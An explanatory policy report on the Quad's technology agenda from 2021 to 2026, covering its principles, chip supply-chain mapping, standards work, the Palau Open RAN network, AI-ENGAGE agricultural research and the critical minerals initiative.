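# The Quad's critical and emerging technology agenda on AI and semiconductors

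## What the Quad is and how its technology agenda began in 2021

The Quad, or Quadrilateral Security Dialogue, is a diplomatic grouping of the United States, India, Japan and Australia. India's Ministry of External Affairs says in *Quad* (2026) that the short name is the formal one. Since March 2021 the four governments have run a joint agenda on "critical and emerging technology", meaning technologies they consider important to security and growth, among them AI, semiconductors (computer chips), advanced telecoms and biotechnology. The grouping itself began after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, when officials from the four countries coordinated aid through a Tsunami Core Group, which they soon disbanded. Shinzo Abe, who became Japan's prime minister in 2006, then pushed for closer ties with Australia and India, and in May 2007 officials from all four countries met in Manila. Tanvi Madan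 writes in *The Rise, Fall, and Rebirth of the 'Quad'* (2017) that the meeting was exploratory and had no formal agenda, but that China protested to each participant before it took place.

The four did not meet again for ten years. Abe resigned in September 2007, and in February 2008 Australia's foreign minister, standing beside his Chinese counterpart, called the Manila talks a "one off". Kevin Rudd, who then led Australia, rejects the common story that his country ended the grouping on its own. In *The Convenient Rewriting of the History of the 'Quad'*, he writes that Abe's successor had little interest and that India's prime minister had already said the Quad "never got going". He adds that American officials did not mention it during his visit to Washington in March 2008. That is weaker evidence, since Australia had announced its exit by then. Officials revived the format in November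 2017, and the leaders held their first summit, by video, on 12 March 2021. Their latest took place in Manila on 17 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026). The four countries have signed no founding treaty, and the Quad has no budget of its own. Sanchari Ghosh points out in the Lowy Institute's *The Quad's accountability gap* that it also has no permanent secretariat and no standing body to carry out what its members announce.

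A Quad commitment is therefore a political promise. If one government fails to do its part, the other three can do little more than complain at the next meeting, because no court has jurisdiction, no penalty applies, and the Quad has no staff to monitor compliance. A commitment applies to a company only when one of the four governments puts it into national law, a grant condition or a contract. Each government also provides its own funding. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) for the March summit lists vaccine aid by country: US$77 million from Australia, $41 million in grants plus new loans from Japan, and at least $100 million from existing American programmes. The leaders' promise in September 2021 to meet every year was not binding either, and the Indian ministry's list of summits shows none for 2025.

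The members mostly like the Quad's loose structure. The German Marshall Fund (2022), drawing on interviews in the four countries, found little support for a secretariat or charter and a shared view that flexibility was an asset. New Kerala (2026) reported that an Indian foreign ministry official was still praising the Quad as "very nimble" in May 2026. Stephen Nagy and Saroj Kumar Rath, in *When personalities eclipse strategy*, instead want a secretariat of 15 to 20 people, rotating between capitals, to keep work going when two members quarrel. Ghosh's evidence supports them on follow-through: the Quad set up a space working group with some fanfare in 2021, but space now gets only a passing mention. However, India guards its freedom to choose its partners and would probably not have joined a much tighter arrangement.

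### The Working Group and its five tasks

At the March 2021 summit the leaders created the Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group. They gave it five tasks:

- develop a statement of principles on technology design, development and use;
- help the four countries coordinate on technical standards, the specifications that let products from different makers work together;
- encourage cooperation on telecoms deployment, on a wider choice of equipment suppliers, and on future telecoms;
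- monitor trends and opportunities in critical and emerging technology, "including biotechnology";
- convene dialogues on critical technology supply chains.

The statement of principles is the only item here that an outsider could later check had been completed. The leaders described the other tasks with verbs like "facilitate", "encourage" and "convene", and a group can fulfil a commitment to convene dialogues by holding a meeting. Matthew Goodman and Dylan Gerstel made a similar point at the time in CSIS's *Allied Technology Cooperation*. They called the Working Group the first concrete step toward a "tech alliance", but said its agenda was mostly dialogues and its scope much narrower than that of the Trade and Technology Council the European Commission was then proposing to Washington.

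The leaders also didn't specify which technologies they meant. The paragraph on monitoring gives only biotechnology as an example, and the fact sheet has no list. Pranay Kotasthane (2021), in *Siliconpolitik*, took this as a sign that the four countries had yet to agree. Kotasthane, who heads the high-tech geopolitics programme at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, traced the term "critical and emerging technologies" to a strategy that the first Trump administration published in October 2020, which listed 20 technologies, including semiconductors. That is a lot for a committee with no staff to cover, and Kotasthane thought the group should first pick a few.

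The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) for the summit of 24 September lists four lines of work for the Working Group: technical standards, the deployment and diversification of 5G mobile networks, "horizon-scanning" (watching for new technologies, starting with biotechnology) and supply chains. Kotasthane, in *The Quad Makes the First Siliconpolitik Move*, read the summit documents as choosing five focus areas: space, biotechnology, 5G, cybersecurity and semiconductors. That reading seems oversimplified, because the fact sheet gives space and cybersecurity their own headings and new groups of officials, and it includes AI, which is missing from his five, under critical and emerging technologies.

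### The 2021 Principles

The statement of principles came out at the same September summit, the leaders' first in person. The White House's *Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use* (2021) has seventeen short points under three headings.

Under "Support universal values", the governments commit to technology that brings "tangible benefits for society" and is compatible with freedom of expression and privacy. They back approaches that promote the "autonomy, agency, and dignity of individuals", and they oppose unfair discrimination in the design or use of technology. The term "human rights" appears only in the preamble, in a phrase about "shared democratic values and respect for universal human rights", and the governments cite no treaty and list no rights.

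The governments mention surveillance in only part of one sentence, where they object to the misuse of technology for "authoritarian surveillance and oppression", alongside terrorism and disinformation. All four countries have police forces and intelligence services that watch people, but the governments offer no test for telling authoritarian surveillance from their own, so the same face-recognition camera could count as either, depending on which country's police bought it.

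Under the heading "Build trust, integrity, and resilience", the governments "expect" suppliers, vendors and distributors to make and maintain secure systems and to be "trustworthy, transparent, and accountable in their practices". They say developers should build in safety and security from the start of a project. They also say theft and illicit transfer of technology "should be addressed", but not by whom. They want resilient and diverse supply chains and plan to work on them with "allies and partners who share our values", so a supplier's home country could matter in addition to the quality of its products. None of these lines mentions China, and Euronews (2021) reported that the leaders did not refer to it in public at the summit.

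More than half of the points come under "Foster healthy competition and international collaboration", and these mostly concern the governments' own conduct. The governments favour open markets in which the best technical solution wins, "including with the help of transparently-awarded state incentives". This wording left room for subsidies, and the United States, India and Japan were all considering or already offering support for chip or electronics factories. The governments also support standards that industry writes by consensus. They promise to lower barriers to sharing research data while protecting research security, make it easier for researchers and skilled workers to move between countries, and draw up shared research agendas, with joint projects "where possible". Governments directly control visas and research grants, so this was the natural place for a firm commitment, but they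 specified no number of visas, amount of funding or date.

For a company or an official trying to apply the Principles, the gaps matter more than the contents. The Principles do not define "critical and emerging technology" or "trustworthy". A telecoms firm that wants to show it meets the standard has no certificate to apply for and no office to apply to. Governments do not have to report on whether they follow the Principles, and nobody reviews whether they do. The leaders invited all nations to support the Principles and hoped to guide "not only the region but the world", but they did not create a way for other countries to sign.

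The words "artificial intelligence" do not occur in the Principles. The general points on security, privacy and discrimination would cover an AI system as they would cover a router, but nothing is specific to AI models, such as a requirement to test a model before release or to disclose what its developer trained it on. The OECD's *Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use* (2025), an entry in its database of AI initiatives, nonetheless lists them under frameworks for trustworthy AI and marks them as non-binding and "Inactive – initiative complete". The September fact sheet does contain one AI measure, a contact group on AI standards and the research that comes before them, with a similar group for advanced communications. Those groups were part of the work that led to a separate set of standards principles in 2023.

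### The chip initiative

Also on 24 September, the leaders launched a Semiconductor Supply Chain Initiative to "map capacity, identify vulnerabilities, and bolster supply-chain security" for chips and their vital components. Mapping capacity means working out who makes what, where and how much. A vulnerability is a point where one accident or political decision could stop production, such as a chemical that only two plants make. Bolstering security could mean many things, from stockpiles to new factories. The leaders did not specify which measures they intended, and they attached no money or deadline to the initiative.

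It is unclear how much of this was new that day. The leaders' *Joint Statement* (White House, 2021) describes them as already "mapping the supply chain of critical technologies and materials, including semiconductors", while a senior American official quoted by Breaking Defense presented "a detailed joint initiative to map overall capacity". Either way, the timing made sense because a worldwide chip shortage was holding up car production. Kotasthane cited a forecast that the car industry would lose $60.6 billion in revenue in 2021.

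Kotasthane fairly called the mapping exercise a welcome first step, since its usefulness depends on governments acting on the results. By May 2022 observers were waiting for a "concrete action plan", in the words of ITIF's *Three Ideas for Four Countries Hunting for Chips* (2022). The Contingency Network, the Quad's arrangement for handling supply risks, did not reach a final memorandum until September 2024.

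### Following one chip through the four countries

To see what there was to map, it helps to know how a chip comes about. Kotasthane divides the work into three stages.

Engineers design a chip's circuit with specialised software, called electronic design automation, and often license ready-made parts of the circuit, such as processor cores, from other firms. Many companies only design chips and own no factory, so the industry calls them "fabless".

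A fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips from wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. The fab coats each wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, and gases then etch away material where the pattern leaves it exposed. The fab repeats this many times to build up layers. A fab that makes chips for other firms is called a foundry. The industry labels each generation of the process in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more onto a chip.

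The last stage is assembly, testing and packaging. Workers and machines cut the wafer into single chips, test them, and mount each one in a casing with the contacts that connect it to a device. This stage needs the most labour and the least capital, so it went to places with lower wages.

By Kotasthane's figures, which mostly date from 2018 to 2021, the design of a mobile phone's main processor probably belongs to an American company. US firms earned 62 per cent of the world's fabless revenue in 2018, and all three leading suppliers of design software operated from the United States. A good part of the engineering may happen in India, where eight of the largest chip companies had design centres that could handle a whole design from start to finish. But India's engineers mostly worked on products that other firms owned, partly because software licences were so expensive and risk capital was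 scarce.

Japan and Australia matter to the chip industry for their materials. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Handotai and Sumco, together made 57 per cent of the world's silicon wafers. Japanese firms also dominated photoresist production and met nearly 70 per cent of demand for etching gas. Australia has silica, the source of silicon, as well as gallium and indium for more specialised chips. At the September summit, its prime minister, Scott Morrison, offered that Australia would supply more critical minerals, the raw materials that technology industries need and few countries produce.

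At this point our processor leaves the Quad. If it is a leading-edge chip, the wafer goes to a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea, because the four Quad countries had no manufacturing at that level. Taiwan alone took 73 per cent of the world's contract foundry revenue in 2018. The foundry needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for processes of 5 nanometres and below, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Many of the foundry's other tools are American, since three of the top five equipment makers had their headquarters in the United States. Packaging is also likely to happen outside the Quad, as Taiwan had 54 per cent of the outsourced market. The chip may then come back to India, where Samsung had built the world's largest phone factory. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Quad must do to build a resilient semiconductor chain* cites an industry estimate that a typical chip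 travels about 25,000 miles during production.

Kotasthane built his case for a Quad chip partnership on this division of labour. He argued that no country can do everything at home, and that the attempt would never end because each new generation of fabs needs another huge investment. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was planning a $12 billion plant in Arizona to make 5-nanometre chips from 2024, but he expected that 5 nanometres would no longer be the leading edge by then. A country with its own fabs would also still depend on others for the remaining steps. Even Intel, which made most of its own chips, relied on 16,000 suppliers around the world. He proposed that the four countries pool their strengths through a consortium to build fabs across the group and a joint fund to make design software cheaper for Quad companies. Some of the fabs would use older processes of 28 nanometres and above,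 which cars and 5G radios would still need.

He assumes that each member has an advantage in a different part of the chain, but his own evidence only loosely supports this. The United States and India are both strong in design. Japan supplies materials for manufacturing, and Australia, by his own account, has no significant presence in any of the three stages. No member leads in packaging or cutting-edge fabrication, which a war or an earthquake around Taiwan would disrupt most. A partnership of these four could make other parts of the chain more resilient and add capacity in older chips, but it could not replace the packaging and cutting-edge fabrication that would be lost.

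Kotasthane knew this, but he thought Taiwan, South Korea and the European Union might hedge or wait, whereas the Quad countries had the clearest motive to outpace China in technology. He proposed that they start as a small "bubble of trust" and bring the others in later. He added that a real partnership would require Washington to loosen its long-standing restrictions on chip technology transfers for its partners. Since he wrote, TSMC has opened a fab in Kumamoto, Japan. Nagy and Rath hold it up as a model for the Quad, although it depends on a Taiwanese company's know-how as well as Japanese government subsidies.

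## Standards, chips, telecoms and research projects, 2022 to 2024

The Quad leaders met in person three more times, in Tokyo on 24 May 2022, in Hiroshima on 20 May 2023 and in Wilmington, Delaware, on 21 September 2024. They turned the loose tasks of 2021, such as a promise to "convene dialogues", into named projects that are easier to follow up. Some of these projects now have suppliers, grant-holders and start dates, but others seem not to have progressed since they were announced.

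### Technical standards

Engineers from companies, universities and governments negotiate technical standards in international bodies. A company that gets its patented method into a standard can charge a licence fee on every product that uses it and has a head start in building such products. Its rivals may have to redesign theirs.

The four Quad countries share information on standards and try to coordinate through the International Standards Cooperation Network. Sources differ on whether it dates from 2022 or 2023. The leaders called the network "new" in their 2022 Tokyo statement and still described it as recently launched a year later in Hiroshima, so they probably announced it in 2022 and officials set it up over the following months. The governments have published very little about what it has done since.

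In Hiroshima the leaders also released principles that Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet publishes as *Quad Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards*. The governments support standard-setting that is "industry-led" and "consensus-based". In practice, companies' engineers, rather than a ministry, propose and draft most of a standard, and it goes forward once the affected parties broadly agree. A footnote defines industry to include academia, civil society and the standards organisations themselves. The principles also include governments and citizens among the parties whose agreement matters.

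The firmest commitments concern process. The four governments say they will encourage companies to take part, support programmes that make it easier to join, and back international standards that follow World Trade Organization rules, which are meant to stop countries from using technical requirements to keep imports out. They also oppose using standards to force technology transfer, as when a foreign company has to hand over its designs to sell in a market. On AI, they ask for "diverse and inclusive data sets". Some of these aims are hard to reconcile with leaving the work to industry, because governments that want a standard to include privacy protections and checks for unwanted bias may have to push for them in a committee where most of the engineers work for companies with other priorities.

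The principles are voluntary, and it would be hard to show that they have changed any standard. By the Wilmington summit, a Quad Standards Sub-Group had started two series of talks between officials and outside experts, one on AI and one on advanced communications. Part of the AI series dealt with conformity assessment, or how to check that a product meets a standard. In May 2026 the foreign ministers announced further work on standards for 6G and digital identity, but again reported no finished standard.

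### From supply-chain principles to the Contingency Network

In Tokyo the leaders reported that they had mapped the Quad's capacity and vulnerabilities in chip supply, as they had set out to do in 2021, but they do not appear to have published the map. They published a Common Statement of Principles on Critical Technology Supply Chains, built around security, transparency, autonomy and integrity. These are general criteria for judging suppliers of chips and other technologies. The statement came with no money and did not oblige any member to build or stockpile anything, so it was not the action plan observers had been waiting for.

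The next step came more than two years later at Wilmington, where the leaders welcomed a final memorandum of cooperation for the Semiconductor Supply Chains Contingency Network. The White House described its purpose in one sentence of a very long fact sheet, as "to facilitate collaboration in addressing semiconductor supply chain risks". Press reports such as Informist's *Enhancing Resilience Quad announce co operation to address semiconductor supply chain risks* (2024) repeated that description. The four governments do not seem to have released the memorandum's text.

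That is a bigger problem for a contingency plan than for a statement of principles, because a plan's usefulness depends on its details. If a fire closed one of Japan's photoresist plants, a useful plan would already have settled which official in Tokyo calls which official in Washington, what stock figures companies have to share, and whether a government can ask a supplier to serve a partner's factory first. It is unclear how much of this, if any, the memorandum covers.

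Josh Rubin, a director for Indo-Pacific affairs at the US National Security Council, told reporters after the summit that the four countries' commerce and industry ministers would meet for the first time "in the coming months" and that he expected them to discuss chips, Business Standard reported. The meeting seems not to have happened. The foreign ministers recorded no such meeting in their July 2025 fact sheet, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *2025 Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2025), or in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026) from their May 2026 meeting.

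There is also no public evidence that anyone has used the Contingency Network. In July 2025 the foreign ministers promised in general terms to expand their work on semiconductors, but in May 2026 they did not mention chips. In October 2026 they announced an effort to identify chokepoints in chip and AI supply chains (Jha, 2026, *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)*), which seems very similar to the mapping exercise that the leaders had reported as done in 2022. The governments may have used the network quietly, since neither officials nor chip companies like to advertise a shortage, but ministers would probably have kept mentioning it if it were working.

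### Open RAN and the Palau project

A mobile network has two main parts. The core identifies subscribers and routes their calls and data. The radio access network, made up of the antennas, radios and computers at cell sites, connects phones to the core. Operators have usually bought all of the radio access network from a single vendor, because each vendor's radios and computers communicate through private interfaces. An operator that wants new radios ten years later must go back to the same vendor or replace the whole radio access network.

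In an Open RAN (Open Radio Access Network) design, the interfaces follow published specifications, so an operator can combine one company's radios with another's computers and software. The US Trade and Development Agency (USTDA), which pays for the early planning of infrastructure projects abroad, lists lower costs and more competition among suppliers as possible benefits for island countries. But somebody has to make the parts work together, and when a call drops, each supplier can blame the others. A small island operator may lack the engineers that a large operator has to resolve these problems.

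In Tokyo the four governments agreed on a memorandum on Open RAN and a wider choice of 5G suppliers, and at Hiroshima they chose Palau, a Pacific island country of fewer than 20,000 people, as the place to try Open RAN. The state-owned Palau National Communications Corporation (PNCC) ran 54 cell sites, which it had last upgraded in 2017, according to the US Trade and Development Agency. The agency gave PNCC an $870,000 grant to hire a US firm for technical help, with proposals due in August 2023. Widelity won the contract and helped PNCC design the tender and assess the bids. The Island Times article *PNCC begins preparation for new 5G mobile network* reports that PNCC's managers and technicians also attended a workshop on 5G and Open RAN under the same programme.

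By the Wilmington summit, the White House put the Quad's commitment to the Open RAN project in Palau at approximately $20 million. This is more than $1,000 per resident, a high figure for a model that other islands are meant to copy. In July 2025 the foreign ministers promised to "take forward lessons learned" from the "deployment" in Palau, although PNCC did not announce its suppliers until 20 February 2026.

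When the announcement came, it did not look much like the textbook version of Open RAN. PNCC (2026) chose Nokia, the Finnish equipment maker, to supply both the core and the nationwide radio access network. The other contracts are for things around the network:

- Dell provides servers and storage;
- LotusFlare provides the platform through which customers manage their service;
- Groundhog Technologies provides software that locates faults and monitors performance;
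- Openmind Networks handles text messaging;
- Giesecke+Devrient supplies SIM cards and their digital equivalent.

PNCC has several suppliers, but only one for the radio network, the part that Open RAN was meant to open to more suppliers. The company describes "a pragmatic approach to Open RAN principles" and says that tendering in separate modules helped it avoid dependence on one vendor. USTDA goes further in *Palau Selects Trusted U.S. Digital Technology Providers*, calling the project the first commercial deployment of Open RAN equipment in the Pacific Islands. The two descriptions are compatible if Nokia's radios have open interfaces, which would let PNCC add another maker's equipment later, but neither organisation explains whether they do. One radio supplier may well be sensible for a country this size, but it makes Palau a weak test of whether a small operator can run a radio network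 with equipment from several makers.

Funding and contracts are also spread unevenly across the Quad. PNCC describes the Quad countries as sponsors, but the funders it names are the US Departments of the Treasury and the Interior and Australia's Department of Home Affairs. It lists no Indian or Japanese funder, and none of the six suppliers is from either country.

The network was still under construction in February 2026, and PNCC expected it to be fully operational by the end of March 2027, almost four years after the Hiroshima summit. The company has designed it so other Pacific countries can share the infrastructure, which could eventually lower the cost per user. In May 2026, the foreign ministers welcomed the choice of "trusted suppliers".

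At Wilmington the leaders also promised more support for Open RAN field trials and for the Asia Open RAN Academy in the Philippines, a training programme for which the United States and Japan had pledged $8 million earlier in 2024. The United States planned to add over $7 million, partly for training in South Asia with Indian institutions. The leaders also offered to explore helping Tuvalu prepare for 5G. The foreign ministers reported nothing on the academy or Tuvalu in their 2025 and 2026 fact sheets, and in July 2025 they still planned only to "consider future deployments".

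### Artificial intelligence in the leaders' statements

AI was a minor item on the leaders' agenda at first. In 2021 they set up the contact group on AI standards but left AI out of their technology principles. The technology passage of the Tokyo statement a year later covered 5G, chips, standards, biotechnology and quantum technology, but not AI. At Hiroshima, the leaders included AI in their support for joint research on emerging technologies for agriculture.

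AI first got its own heading in the fact sheet at Wilmington. The leaders supported "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and endorsed existing work by others: the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 to agree on guidance for developers of advanced AI; the Global Partnership on AI's ministerial declaration from New Delhi; and a UN General Assembly resolution. They also wanted "interoperability" among national AI governance systems. For example, if two countries recognise each other's checks, a company that passes an assessment in one does not have to repeat it in the other.

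This was a shift in attention, but the leaders set no requirements for AI companies and no joint tests for models. The only new funding under the AI heading was for farm research. BioExplore, a biotechnology project, was to receive an initial $2 million to use AI to study living organisms in the four countries. The foreign ministers did not report on the project in July 2025 or May 2026.

### AI-ENGAGE

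The farm research programme, Advancing Innovations for Empowering NextGen Agriculture (AI-ENGAGE), is the best documented of these projects. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs it with the Japan Science and Technology Agency, Australia's national science agency CSIRO and the Indian Council of Agricultural Research. The four signed a memorandum of cooperation in time for the Wilmington summit, where the leaders announced at least $7.5 million in "funding opportunities". Proposals were due the following January. In *AI-ENGAGE encourages collaboration on emerging technologies and agriculture*, the NSF described the programme as the Quad's first collaboration in basic research with a practical use in view.

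Each team had to include researchers from at least three of the four countries. JST (2026) counted 46 proposals, 29 of them from teams spanning all four. The NSF coordinated a review by experts from the participating countries, and the agencies then agreed on six winners. The three-year projects began on 1 October 2025, but the agencies did not announce them until February 2026.

| US lead | What the team is developing | Partner countries |
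|---|---|---|
| Purdue University | Drones and ground robots that detect and treat disease in apple orchards | Australia, India, Japan |
| Iowa State University | "BRIDGE", a phone app and chatbot for identifying pests and crop diseases | Australia, India, Japan |
| Kansas State University | "Smart Scout", a camera system that estimates soybean yield and spots fallen plants | Australia, India, Japan |
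| Missouri University of Science and Technology, with the University of Tennessee | "HARVEST", a system for managing pests and nutrients in corn and rice | Australia, India, Japan |
| Cornell University | Image analysis to speed up the breeding of tomatoes, onions and strawberries | Australia, India, Japan |
| Washington State University | Models that predict from a wheat plant's genes which lines are worth breeding | India, Japan |

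CSIRO's *AI projects for future ready agriculture under Quad initiative* (2026) omits India from its account of the Cornell project. This is probably a mistake, because JST names a vegetable breeder at Punjab Agricultural University as the Indian lead and assigns the onion work to the Indian team.

The projects divide the work so that each country contributes. In Smart Scout, the Japanese team builds a model that recognises "lodging", when a crop falls over before harvest. The Americans build the mobile camera system, the Indians estimate yield and turn the results into advice for farmers, and the Australians test everything on a demonstration farm. In the BRIDGE project, researchers adapt models trained on worldwide data to local pests and weeds, so a farmer in one country can benefit from pictures taken in another.

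Each agency funds only its own country's researchers, with about $2.4 million coming from the NSF and a combined $4 million from the other three. The $6.4 million total is somewhat less than the sum announced at Wilmington. Divided among the 23 national teams over three years, it averages about $93,000 per team per year, which might pay for a researcher or two and some equipment. This is an ordinary, modest academic grant programme, but the Quad promised it in 2023, opened a competition in 2024 and had scientists at work by late 2025. The Contingency Network has not made comparable progress. The teams are just over a year into their work, so it is too early to judge whether farmers will benefit.

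### The Quad Fellowship and the Quad Investors Network

In September 2021 the White House announced a fellowship for 100 graduate students a year, 25 from each member country, to study science, technology, engineering and mathematics at American universities. The first cohort of 100 started in 2023. The second followed in 2024, when the programme, by then run by the Institute of International Education, opened to students from Southeast Asia. Japan offered support for fellows to study in Japan, and Google, the Pratt Foundation and Western Digital agreed to help pay for the next cohort. India separately promised 50 scholarships of $10,000 each for four-year undergraduate engineering degrees.

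The total number of fellows is harder to establish because the leaders at Wilmington gave no figure for the second cohort. The much larger numbers in Quad documents, such as "well over 1,300 fellowships" by 2024, are for a separate programme for infrastructure specialists. In July 2025 the foreign ministers still expected another cohort, including students based in Japan. In May 2026 they wrote only that the Quad "has supported various fellowship programs over the years" and would keep looking for opportunities, so it is unclear whether the original fellowship is still taking students.

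The Quad Investors Network, which launched at Hiroshima, is a nonprofit that introduces investors to technology companies and public institutions in the four countries but does not distribute Quad money. Executive Gov (2023) reported that its advisory board included Thomas Bell, chief executive of the defence contractor Leidos, and the venture capitalist Jim Breyer. The network began with working groups on AI, semiconductors, quantum information science and mobile networks, and a fifth on clean energy and critical minerals.

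At Wilmington, the White House credited the Quad Investors Network with supporting "ten major strategic investments and partnerships" that year, in critical minerals, renewable energy, cybersecurity and aerospace. AI and semiconductors were not on that list, although each had its own working group. The Quantum Insider's *Australia, India, Japan and U.S. Announce Continued Support for Quad Investors Network* (2024) cites examples including rare earth supply chains and hypersonic aircraft systems. The White House did not name the companies, the sums or what the network contributed, so its account does not show which deals would have gone ahead anyway. The network had also signed a memorandum with the Chiba Institute of Technology for a startup campus in Tokyo, was planning a venture accelerator there with two universities, and had produced a report on quantum technology.

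The current status of the Quad Investors Network is unclear. The foreign ministers left it out of their fact sheets in July 2025 and May 2026. At Manila in November 2026, the leaders announced a Quad Business Leaders' Forum for early 2027, which has a similar aim of promoting commercial deals. The network does not appear in the Australian Prime Minister's text of their press release.

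## The technology agenda in Trump's second term, 2025 to 2026

When the Quad's foreign ministers met in Washington on 1 July 2025, they cut the group's long list of activities to four priorities: maritime security and cross-border crime, the economy and economic security, critical and emerging technology, and disaster relief. The narrowing had begun that January, when the ministers first met under the new Trump administration. The Indian news site The Wire notes that climate change and Ukraine disappeared from their statements then and have not returned.

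Technology remained a priority, but the ministers placed their new flagship project, the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative, under economic security. In the *Joint Statement from the Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Washington* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), they warned that relying on any one country to refine minerals left their industries open to "economic coercion, price manipulation, and supply chain disruptions", but did not name the country. The initiative's two main aims, according to the accompanying fact sheet from the same ministry, are to diversify supply and recover minerals from electronic waste. The fact sheet includes no budget for the initiative and no new chip or AI project.

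### Why chips and AI hardware depend on minerals

A chip is mostly silicon, which is plentiful, but manufacturers also need small amounts of many other elements. They use tungsten for the contacts between transistors and the wiring above them, and gallium compounds for chips that handle radio signals or high power. Rare earths go into wafer-polishing powders and into the strong magnets used in hard drives and the precise motors of chipmaking machines. An AI data centre uses all of these, and often has backup batteries containing lithium and graphite.

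Refining is usually a bigger obstacle than mining. Gallium, for example, is mostly a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, so a country with plenty of bauxite produces no gallium unless a company adds a recovery step. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Operationalising the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative* (2026), China dominates 19 of 20 important mineral supply chains, and in 2024 the Quad countries bought between 55 and 80 per cent of their imports of key minerals, batteries and magnets from China. They also depend on China as a customer, since Australia sends 95 per cent of its lithium exports there. The centre, at the University of Sydney, worked with the US State Department on this project, so it has some reason to stress the danger, but China's lead in refining is not in serious doubt.

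New refineries face three problems. Subsidised Chinese production can push prices so low that a competitor never earns back its investment. Chinese companies hold the patents on many of the best refining techniques, and China restricts access to those techniques. A new plant also needs permits, ore and committed buyers at about the same time, which is hard to arrange across several countries.

China can also refuse export licences. As of July 2026, the United States Studies Centre expected China to reintroduce broad controls in November. Under these controls, a product made abroad would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of its value. For example, a machine assembled in Japan could need a licence because its motors contain rare-earth magnets.

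Quad members have already built some alternatives in smaller groups. The Australian company Lynas is central to a supply chain between Australia and Japan, the only one outside China that takes heavy rare earths from mine to magnet. India and Japan are working on another, and Australia, Japan and the United States are partners in a project to recover gallium in Australia. The new initiative could help finance more such projects, but all four countries may not need to take part in each one.

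### Two years without a summit

In July 2025 the ministers still expected India to host a leaders' summit "later this year". That summit did not take place, and the leaders did not meet until November 2026, more than two years after Wilmington.

Dhruva Jaishankar, who heads the policy institute ORF America, puts this down largely to disputes between Washington and New Delhi. In *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement*, he cites American tariffs and Trump's dealings with the military leadership of Pakistan, which India accuses of supporting attacks on its territory. The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026) reports that Trump declined to travel to India without a trade deal. Experts at the Stimson Center (2026), a Washington policy institute, also blame worsening US relations with India. None of the four governments has given this explanation in public.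 When reporters asked in May 2026, Australian Foreign Minister Penny Wong said that a summit depended on "the availability of leaders" and that Trump was busy with the Middle East.

The foreign ministers kept meeting, twice in 2025 and three times in 2026, although in Manila on 22 July 2026 they issued only a short text on Southeast Asia. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Joint Press Release on Cooperation with ASEAN by the Quad Foreign Ministers* (2026) lists technology as a shared priority but attaches no project to it. The "sherpas", the senior officials who prepare summits, met in Delhi on 3 September, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-Australia-India-U.S. (Quad) Sherpas’ Meeting* (2026).

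The Palau network and the AI-ENGAGE farm research projects also moved ahead during the gap between summits. Both already had funding and an organisation in charge, so they probably needed little from the leaders. The Contingency Network for chips had neither, and the long wait for a summit is unlikely to have helped it.

### The $20 billion for critical minerals

The minerals initiative got its first detailed plan in New Delhi on 26 May 2026. In the *Quad critical minerals initiative Framework* (2026), which the Australian Foreign Minister published, the four governments "intend to mobilize up to $20 billion" for mining, processing and recycling. Governments and private companies are to provide the money through "new and existing efforts".

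The phrase "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, and both private investment and existing government programmes count towards the total. Nagaraj Naidu of India's foreign ministry told reporters that the figure reflected "what each Quad partner was actually doing", The Wire reported. The Stimson Center fairly describes it as "a target, not committed funding", while the United States Studies Centre's word "commitment" is too strong. The governments gave no national shares or deadline, so an outsider cannot work out how much of the money is new.

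Under the Framework, governments could offer loans, guarantees, insurance or subsidies, buy shares in a project, or sign an "offtake" agreement, which is a promise to buy what a plant produces. A project qualifies if it is in a Quad country, has an operator with headquarters in one, or supplies a Quad market, so an African mine that sells to a Japanese refinery would count.

The four governments also agreed to consider "price mechanisms" against unfair competition, but they promised only to study whether joint measures were feasible. One possible mechanism is a guaranteed minimum price. If a new refinery needed $100 per kilogram of metal to cover its costs and the market price fell to $60, a government guaranteeing $100 would pay the $40 difference, and the refinery could stay open. This would address the low prices that deter investors, but it could become expensive. The governments also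 plan to share advice on faster permits and to strengthen their powers to review mineral deals that threaten national security.

India's Ministry of Mines was to lead the next working-level meeting. In October the United States announced $10 million for facilities that recover minerals from waste in India and Southeast Asia. This appears to be the only specific new sum any member has announced so far, and it equals 0.05% of the $20 billion.

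### Standards for 6G and digital identity

In New Delhi the ministers also agreed on a project for 6G, the generation of mobile networks after 5G. Companies are still negotiating how 6G will work, so now is a good time to coordinate. The project covers telecoms and Open RAN standards, and the ministers planned separate talks between officials and outside experts on training more people for standards work.

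For digital identity, they planned a workshop to write what the Australian Foreign Minister calls a technical "translation guide". Countries have different rules for proving who someone is online, and they may use different terms for how thoroughly an issuer has checked a person's documents. A guide could help an Australian bank work out which Indian digital credential meets its requirements, but it would not oblige the bank to accept one. In October the ministers reported that they were still mapping the standards.

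### Pax Silica

According to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting Joint Statement* (2026), the ministers in New Delhi welcomed Pax Silica "as a pillar of our shared economic security agenda". Pax Silica is an American-led effort to coordinate the AI supply chain, and all four Quad countries belong to it. Its members outside the Quad include South Korea, whose factories make the leading-edge chips and memory that the Quad countries mostly have to import.

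The ministers described a "full technology stack" that runs from critical minerals and advanced manufacturing to semiconductors, computing power and trusted networks. They welcomed efforts to "deepen partnership" across the stack but gave little detail on how this would work, and set out no joint budget, investment rules or division of tasks between Pax Silica and the Quad.

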